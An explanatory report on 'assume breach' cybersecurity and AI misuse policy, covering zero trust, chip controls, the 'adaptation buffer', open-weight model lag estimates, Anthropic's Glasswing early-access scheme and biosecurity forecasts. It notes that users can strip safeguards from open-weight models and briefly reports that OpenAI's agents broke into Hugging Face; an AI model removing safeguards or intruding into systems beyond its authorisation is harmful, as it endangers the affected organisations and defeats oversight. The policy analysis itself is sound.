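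Organisations also divide their networks to limit what one intruder can reach. An intruder may eventually reach every computer in an undivided network of 1,000. If the network is split into 20 sections of 50 computers, and the intruder has a 10 per cent chance of crossing into each of the other 19 sections, the expected number of computers reached is 145.

The last precaution is to rehearse recovery. In 2017 Russian military hackers released NotPetya, a program that spread from Ukraine and wiped computers around the world. The White House put the damage at $10 billion. The shipping company Maersk lost nearly all the servers that controlled access to its network. It recovered because a power cut had kept one of them, in Ghana, offline during the attack. Practising a rebuild from backups would have shown the company beforehand that it had no safe copy of these servers.

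Most of these measures provide resilience, and the monitoring provides detection. But people who assume a breach still try to keep intruders out, and they add more defenses because they no longer rely on the first one.

### How far federal agencies have got

President Biden ordered federal agencies to plan for zero trust in May 2021, days after criminals forced the shutdown of Colonial Pipeline, a major fuel supplier. In January 2022 the White House budget office gave agencies until the end of September 2024 to list all their devices, encrypt traffic inside their networks, and require staff to log in with a method that a fake website couldn't copy, such as a physical security key.

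In September 2024 the federal chief information officer, Clare Martorana, said that the 24 largest agencies had each met more than 90 per cent of the targets, based on the agencies' own reports. The GAO independently checked a related requirement and found much worse results. Agencies had until August 2023 to keep detailed records of network activity, which investigators need to trace an intruder. Only 3 of the 23 agencies the GAO examined met the deadline, and 17 hadn't reached even the basic level. The Defense Department has until September 2027 to meet its own zero-trust targets.

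A test by CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, also showed how far practice can lag behind policy. In 2023 its staff posed as attackers and broke into a large civilian agency, where they went undetected for about five months. They took control of the agency's main Windows network, then used its trusted connections to enter other organisations. The test covered only one agency and took place before the 2024 deadline.

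### Has assuming breach reduced the harm?

The best-known figures on detection come from Mandiant, a security company now owned by Google. Among the intrusions it investigated, the median time before the victim learned of the attack fell from 416 days in 2011 to 11 days in 2024.

Better monitoring probably explains part of this fall, but criminals also changed their methods. Ransomware gangs reveal themselves when they lock a victim's files and demand payment. When attackers revealed an intrusion in 2024, the median was 5 days, compared with 26 when another outsider, such as the police, raised the alarm. Mandiant's clients also aren't a random sample of victims.

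Evidence on the cost of breaches is weaker still. IBM, which sells security services, reported in 2021 that a breach cost companies with mature zero-trust systems an average of $3.28 million, compared with $5.04 million for companies without zero trust. The companies with mature systems may simply have been better run. Every company in the study had suffered a breach, so the comparison can't show whether zero trust prevents breaches.

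The official figures don't settle the question either. Losses reported to the FBI's Internet crime centre rose from $6.9 billion in 2021 to $16.6 billion in 2024, but most came from scams in which victims sent money willingly, which dividing a network doesn't prevent. No official series measures how far intruders spread after breaking in, which is what zero trust is supposed to limit.

The evidence is better for one component, requiring a second proof of identity besides a password. Microsoft researchers estimated in 2023 that this reduced the risk of an account takeover by about 99 per cent. They compared accounts that had the protection with accounts that didn't, so some of the difference may reflect more careful owners. It is still the clearest measured success of the "assume breach" era, although it works by keeping intruders out.

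### Who should fix the software?

Critics worry that assuming breach excuses insecure software. If every customer expects to be hacked, a software company can sell a faulty product and leave its customers to buy monitoring tools. Jen Easterly, then director of CISA, argued in 2023 that people had come to see it as normal for companies to release products with many defects.

The underlying problem is that companies seldom pay for the damage caused by flaws they could have prevented. Suppose preventing a flaw would cost a company $1 million, while the flaw would cost each of 10,000 customers $1,000. Prevention would save $9 million overall, but a company that bears none of the customers' losses has little reason to spend the money.

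Many security flaws are preventable. Google reported that memory-safety errors, a common programming mistake, fell from 76 per cent of vulnerabilities in its Android system in 2019 to 24 per cent in 2024, after its programmers began writing most new code in languages designed to prevent such errors. The figures are the company's own, but they suggest that one kind of breach can become much rarer even if breaches in general remain certain.

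Biden's 2023 cybersecurity strategy proposed making software companies legally liable if they failed to take reasonable precautions, but Congress hasn't passed such a law. His administration did require companies that sold software to the government to declare that they followed secure methods. The Trump administration withdrew that general requirement in January 2026, calling it burdensome and unproven. The European Union has gone further with its Cyber Resilience Act, which from December 2027 will require makers of most digital products to design them securely and supply security updates, with fines of up to €15 million or 2.5 per cent of worldwide turnover.

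Liability could discourage small firms, and nobody can write a large program without errors, so punishing every flaw would be unreasonable. If the rule instead punished companies for ignoring well-known precautions, customers would still have to prepare for the remaining breaches.

### When defenders can learn from attacks

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan cite the response to computer worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, as a model for dealing with other kinds of misuse. Companies paid people to report flaws, tested their programs automatically and distributed repairs faster. Neither companies nor governments restricted access to computers. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the transition was painful, and that for a time 15-year-olds could bring down major websites.

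Academic evidence supports the claim that software can improve in this way. In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter studied more than seven years of security flaws in the OpenBSD operating system. People reported flaws in its original code less often as programmers fixed them. But the median flaw lasted at least 2.6 years, and OpenBSD's programmers cared unusually strongly about security.

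Defenders can learn this way only if attacks are frequent and survivable, repairs reach everyone quickly, and what an attack destroys can be restored.

| Condition | Ordinary computer intrusion | Engineered pandemic | Nuclear attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent, survivable attacks | Yes | No, though natural outbreaks give some practice | No |
| Rapid repair for everyone | Often within days, if users install it | A vaccine takes months to develop and distribute | No |
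| Restoring what was lost | Usually, from backups | Not the dead | Neither the dead nor, for years, the city |

How fast defenders improve depends heavily on how often they are attacked. Suppose defenders learn enough from each attack to reduce the harm from the next by 5 per cent. With one attack a week, the harm per attack falls by 93 per cent within a year. With one every 50 years, it falls by less than 10 per cent in a century. Wildavsky's trial and error therefore works well when attacks come weekly but is nearly useless when they come decades apart.

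Some computer attacks also don't meet these conditions. NotPetya spread around the world within hours, and an attack that cut off a region's electricity in winter could cause deaths, which backups can't reverse. Patches also work only if defenders install them before attackers exploit the flaw, and AI systems that find software flaws may give defenders less time to do so.

Limiting what an intruder can reach doesn't depend on learning from earlier attacks, so it is easier to apply outside computer security. The locks that Kennedy ordered for American nuclear weapons in Europe made it hard for someone who seized a bomb to set it off. A laboratory can require two people to be present whenever anyone opens a freezer of anthrax, which makes theft harder even for a trusted scientist.

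## How does the belief shape policy on AI misuse?

Most people who write about AI misuse expect dangerous capabilities to spread and someone to use them in an attack. They disagree about how long governments can delay the spread and how much effort they should put into doing so. Some want strict controls to keep the most dangerous models from terrorists. Others would settle for a delay of months and put most of their effort into defences.

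### Treating chips like uranium

One of the fullest cases for restriction is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. They think rival states can deter each other from reckless AI projects by threatening sabotage, but that terrorists are less predictable, so states also have to limit what terrorists can do.

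One plan starts by controlling the advanced chips that developers need to train and run large models. Sellers would need a licence that names the chips and the buyer, and inspectors would visit data centres to check that the chips were still there. A chip could also estimate its position by timing signals from several landmarks. The estimate would be accurate only to tens or hundreds of kilometres, but that is usually enough to show which country the chip is in. A smuggled chip could then switch itself off.

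The next part of the policy is to protect a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, alter it and remove its safeguards. Hendrycks and his co-authors don't expect companies to keep weights from a superpower's spies, since the attempt would take years and drive away foreign researchers. They aim to stop terrorists from getting the weights and employees from leaking them on principle. They also want an international agreement against publishing the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist.

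Companies would train models to refuse dangerous requests, filter their inputs and outputs, and check who their customers are. A virologist who proved her identity and her need could get fuller access. Developers would be presumed partly liable if someone used their model to cause great harm.

Hendrycks and colleagues say that nonproliferation, their term for these restrictions, is "not a permanent solution to malicious use" but gives governments time to strengthen infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment. They therefore hold the conditional form of the inevitability belief, that catastrophe is likely unless governments act and that restriction has to come early.

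### A target that keeps getting cheaper

Toner agrees that people will attempt attacks, but thinks a long effort to deny access would fail and threaten freedom. Her argument depends on distinguishing policies that target the frontier, meaning the most capable models at any given time, from policies that target a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid.

The most advanced AI models keep getting more expensive to train, so only a few companies can build them, and governments can watch those companies. But once a capability exists, it gets cheaper to reproduce as chips improve and engineers find less expensive ways to train models. Bernardi and colleagues give the example of GPT-3, a language model released in 2020. Training it cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing, and two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for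 a tenth of that.

If costs kept falling at that rate, a capability that took $1 billion to develop would cost $100 million after two years, $10 million after four and $1 million after six. A regulator could start by licensing a handful of companies and later have to monitor thousands. Toner imagines a world in which a bomb needed less uranium each year. Inspectors would begin with enrichment plants and eventually have to investigate anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

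Hendrycks's comparison between chips and uranium therefore holds only while a dangerous capability remains expensive. Toner accepts that export controls could limit how many countries or companies build clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips, but the controls can't stop someone from stacking eight chips in a basement. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, training costs are no longer the main barrier, because everyone else pays only to run the model. *Open-weight models*, a collection of studies by the research group Epoch AI, includes a 2025 finding that models able to run on a consumer graphics card match the best models from a year or less earlier.

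### The adaptation buffer

Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a dangerous capability's first appearance and its wide availability. During that time, governments and companies know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. She suggests that they build defensive tools with the best models, help power and water companies rework their security, plan for recovery from a large cyberattack, and invest in vaccines that work against many viruses. She offers the list as a sketch, since she isn't a specialist in cybersecurity or biosecurity.

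Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying wide release, which Toner supports, and researchers can lengthen it by forecasting a capability before it arrives. Suppose a defence takes 24 months to build and open models trail the frontier by six months. Defenders then need either 18 months' warning before the capability first appears or a restriction that extends the lag to 24 months. The warning is probably easier to get, but it helps only if someone acts on it.

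Toner and Hendrycks both want to delay access and use the time to prepare, so their dispute is narrower than it looks. They disagree about how much intrusion the delay justifies and which task should get most of the money. Toner reads Hendrycks and his co-authors as wanting to block access indefinitely, which fits their proposals to track chips better than it fits their remark about buying time.

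She also suspects that some advocates of nonproliferation worry at least as much about AI systems escaping human control, but talk about terrorists because that sounds more respectable. She bases this on her own conversations, which can't show how common it is. If she is right, some people who call misuse inevitable want the restrictions mainly for another reason, so evidence about terrorists won't change their minds.

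Toner doesn't promise that adaptation will work. A new technique might suddenly make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking, leaving no buffer in which to adapt. Several threats might also arrive together, within a few years, and she says she wouldn't like society's chances if they did.

### Where defences can act

Bernardi and his co-authors divide the path to harm into five stages: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and the harm has wider effects. Restricting models acts on development and spread. They use "adaptation" for measures that take the spread as given and act on the last three stages.

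Three types of measure can reduce the expected harm from an AI-assisted attack on a power grid. Governments can make an attempt less likely by agreeing to pursue cyberterrorists across borders ("avoidance"). Engineers can repair the grid's software so that an attempt fails ("defence"). Hospitals can keep generators, and operators can practise restarting the grid ("remedy"). If each type halved the part of the risk it acts on, the expected harm would fall by seven eighths.

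This framework is useful because it doesn't depend on believing that the spread is inevitable, so readers who think it merely possible can use it too. However, some avoidance measures, such as DNA screening, are restrictions, so an argument for adaptation can include a good deal of restriction outside AI.

Bernardi and his co-authors also explain why safeguards on models aren't enough to prevent misuse. Some developers will release models without them, people with access to the weights can often remove them cheaply, and thieves may steal a protected model. They recommend releasing new models in stages so that society has longer to respond. They warn, though, that society can be slow to act even on known dangers, as it was for decades with smoking.

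### Is nonproliferation brittle?

In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan go further than Toner. They call nonproliferation brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. One advance that made models cheaper to train could defeat it, and the damage would be worse if society had neglected its other defences in the meantime. They write that dangerous capabilities will "inevitably become widely available", but they don't treat catastrophe as inevitable.

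Hendrycks and his co-authors can reply that their plan has several layers, but this is only partly convincing because the layers can fail together. If a developer publishes a dangerous model's weights, secrecy no longer protects the model, users can remove its refusals, and nobody checks who is using it. Chip tracking would still hinder anyone who needed thousands of chips, but not someone who needed eight.

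Kapoor and Narayanan were answering the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepts their view that AI will change the labour market slowly but not their view of its dangers. Thompson argues that AI differs from earlier technologies because its abilities emerge in ways that even developers don't foresee, and that it may quickly become dangerous in many fields. He thinks this justifies extraordinary government action, including stopping companies from selling products that are too dangerous.

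Kapoor and Narayanan consider an intervention more extraordinary if it acts before anyone has shown harm, burdens people who aren't responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They regard chip export controls as modest and think voluntary testing before release could give defenders useful time. They object to giving the government authority over which models anyone may publish, as serious enforcement would require.

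Thompson's objection is a real problem for the adaptation buffer. If nobody foresees a capability, defenders can't start early and have only the lag between closed and open models in which to prepare. But restriction is also harder when capabilities are unforeseen, because a government that doesn't know what a model can do must either restrict every large model or guess which ones are dangerous. Wildavsky thought ignorance was a reason to build general resilience, except where a first disaster would leave no chance to try again. Thompson is therefore most persuasive about harms that are both unforeseen and irreversible.

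Kapoor and Narayanan's case is weakest on government. Resilience requires money from Congress and cooperation among many agencies, states and companies, and they admit that the United States does this badly. Restriction requires action against only a few companies. They conclude that the country should get better at ordinary policymaking. That is reasonable advice, but the improvement may take longer than the buffer lasts.

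### How long is the buffer?

Researchers estimate the buffer by finding which closed models the best open-weight models match and how old those closed models are. Anyone can download an open-weight model, whereas users can access a closed model only through its developer. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and Epoch AI have published the main estimates.

| Estimate | What it measures | Lag of open models |
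|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| AISI, tests during 2025 | Cyber capability | 6–10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber capability | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber capability | 6–7 months |

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares open and closed models on two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, ranging from novice to expert level, GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated company network, where a full attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released just under seven months earlier. The simulated network had no active defenders, so neither result shows how the models would fare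 against a well-protected company.

The open models were also cheaper to run. AISI found that a long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with the closed models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open model, which got less far. A criminal could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with a closed model, and so may not need the best model.

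The estimates don't show a clear trend. The gap AISI measured narrowed, while the gap Epoch measured in general capability grew slightly, and the two groups use different tests. The choice of test can change the result. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (2026), Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, beat leading American models at finding known flaws, scoring 84.5 per cent. Epoch AI combined several tests and placed the same model six to seven months behind.

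*How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that public benchmarks understate how far open models lag by almost a factor of two, possibly because developers tune their models to tests they can see. If the post is right, a measured lag of four months could be nearly eight. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that a joint British and American evaluation also found a wide gap on the hardest tasks. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was the best open model on cyber tasks at the time.

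The average lag may also be a poor guide to when open models will reach the next dangerous capability. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 produced some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen. AISI cautions that its results don't predict how soon open models will match those jumps. At Epoch's lag of six to seven months, an open model as capable as Mythos Preview would arrive in October or November 2026. According to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing as Claude Mythos Preview Reaches 150 More Organizations*, Anthropic's own forecast in June was six to twelve months, or December 2026 to June 2027.

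### What fits into seven months?

A good software team can repair many flaws in seven months, but larger defences take longer. American federal agencies had 40 months between Biden's order to plan for zero trust and the main deadline, and many still missed related targets. Toner listed DNA screening among the useful defences in 2025, and the White House issued its binding policy on screening more than a year later. In 2001, producing new smallpox vaccine would have taken at least two years.

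A buffer of this length therefore suits work that organisations already know how to do. They can install updates, separate critical machines from the rest of a network, test their backups and buy equipment that is in stock. Governments can't build vaccine factories or replace a national grid's control systems in that time, so they would have to start before anyone demonstrated the dangerous capability.

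Even this may overstate the time available for software. In October 2026 Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes in its source code but had not yet sent them to users. Attackers can use a published fix to locate the flaw, so defenders also have to shorten the time between writing a fix and delivering it to users.

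### Giving defenders the model first

Developers have tried to use the buffer by giving new models to defenders first. The largest trial is the scheme Anthropic describes in *Project Glasswing* (2026), announced on 7 April 2026. It gave about 50 organisations, but not the public, access to Mythos Preview to look for flaws in important software. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), Anthropic says this gave defenders a "window of time" before similar models became generally available, which is the same idea as Toner's buffer.

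CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that the partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, and that Anthropic found about 5,500 more by scanning open-source software. More than 33,000 of the total were serious. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (2026) adds that the partners' figures come from only 33 organisations, and that developers had released over 9,300 patches, or about seven for every hundred flaws, although one patch can repair several.

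Anthropic's public record of findings looks worse. Patrick Garrity analysed it in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), a post from VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws. By 2 November Anthropic had claimed 37,966 findings and marked 217 of them (0.6 per cent) as fixed.

Most of those findings were unconfirmed, however, so a fairer comparison counts only flaws that someone could have fixed. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that Anthropic had listed 7,349 findings, of which 5,276 remained after it removed duplicates and withdrawn reports. Anthropic had not yet told the software's maintainers about 193 of these. Of the 5,083 flaws the maintainers knew about, they had fixed 217, or about 4 per cent, though some fixes may not have been recorded.

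The two sets of figures differ partly because different people have to do the repairs. Many Glasswing partners employ security teams and were scanning their own products. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. In *The zero-days are numbered*, Mozilla argues that defenders finally have a chance to win decisively.

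Open-source projects often rely on a few maintainers, some of them volunteers. According to a May news report reposted on longform.social, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious bugs Anthropic had sent them, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports. By early November, he had examined 34 of them with the help of his tools and found that 19 weren't vulnerabilities. Checking a wrong report takes time that a maintainer could have spent on a real flaw.

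Anthropic wrote in its May update that progress now depended on how fast people could verify, disclose and patch flaws. In August it announced a $35 million fund for open-source security. In October it said it had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate flaws, and it launched a tool that lets maintainers request scans and sort the results themselves. The tool may help maintainers who want it, but it also gives them work that Anthropic used to do.

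Outsiders can't easily check how much the programme has achieved. Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that Anthropic withheld the details, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Mythos is too dangerous for the public* reports that independent researchers had no access to test Anthropic's claims. Garrity found 442 officially catalogued flaws that he could attribute to Anthropic, only two of which attackers were known to have exploited. That could mean defenders dealt with the flaws before attackers could exploit them, or that most of the flaws were of little use to attackers.

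This evidence suggests that early access helps organisations that can already repair their own software. It has done much less for projects short of staff, which gain little from the delay unless someone also pays for the repairs.

### Who was left out?

Few of the first partners were power, water or healthcare organisations. Anthropic added about 150 more partners in June, in more than 15 countries, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Expands Mythos Access to 150 More Organizations* reports that the company chose many from those sectors. In October, Anthropic replaced the scheme with three levels of access. Security teams, infrastructure operators and open-source maintainers can apply for the lowest level. The highest level, for testing systems such as power grids, requires joint vetting by Anthropic and the US government.

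Access to a model would not help a small hospital much. The hospital buys its software, so it needs the supplier to fix flaws and its own staff to install the updates. Kapoor and Narayanan name schools, hospitals and small government agencies among the systems most at risk, and these have the fewest people to install updates.

Open models partly fill the gap. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, the company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a defence against one attack can stop millions more. A critic quoted in the same article replies that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can. Both may be right, since Hugging Face has engineers who can deploy a new model within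 hours.

OpenAI has set limits similar to Anthropic's. In September 2026 it announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability under its safety rules. It limited the model's full cyber functions to a small group of testers, while the public version refuses advanced requests. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that both companies require organisations to register before using the strongest functions.

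Z.ai set a much shorter restriction, holding back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks in August while selected security partners tested the model. Two weeks adds only about a tenth to a buffer of four to seven months. The delay could still help a defender as fast as Mozilla, which made hundreds of fixes in a month. But Z.ai couldn't extend it after publishing the weights, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic can keep or tighten their limits.

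The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of some closed models, but The Next Web reports that it doesn't yet cover open ones. Limits on closed models give defenders time only until an open model is as capable, so the least restrictive developer able to build one largely determines how much time they get.

### What biosecurity experts expect

Cyber tests can't show how long the buffer is for biological weapons, or whether safeguards would help. The Forecasting Research Institute asked whether safeguards would help in its 2025 study of human-caused epidemics with more than 100,000 deaths. The respondents were 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting competitions.

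The median expert put the chance of such an epidemic at 0.3 per cent a year. The estimate rose to 1.5 per cent if AI could match a team of leading virologists at solving laboratory problems. It fell to 0.4 per cent if companies also put strong safeguards on their models and governments required screening of DNA orders. The table shows what these rates would mean if they stayed constant.

| Condition | Yearly chance | Within 10 years | Within 100 years |
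|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% | 3% | 26% |
| AI matches leading virologists | 1.5% | 14% | 78% |
| The same, with safeguards and screening | 0.4% | 4% | 33% |

The median expert expected the safeguards to remove over 90 per cent of the risk that AI added. Experts who thought misuse unavoidable would have forecast almost the same risk with and without them. The expected harm came from AI without safeguards, so the forecast supports the conditional form of the inevitability belief and counts against the fatalistic one.

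The estimates are still judgements about a situation nobody had observed. Most of the experts expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but when researchers ran the test in 2025, an OpenAI model had already done so. Since the experts misjudged when AI would gain this capability, they may also have misjudged its effects. The trial with novices showed that a model that answers laboratory questions well may not make an inexperienced person much better at laboratory work.

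The safeguards in the forecast may also be harder to keep than the experts assumed. A company can maintain protections on a closed model, but users can remove them from an open one, and open models have trailed closed ones by months. DNA screening doesn't have this weakness, because a supplier can refuse an order regardless of which model the customer consulted.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that efforts to build resilience to AI are uneven and largely untested. The new American screening policy is uneven because it binds researchers who receive federal money but not private buyers who receive none, and untested because nobody yet knows how many dangerous orders it will stop.
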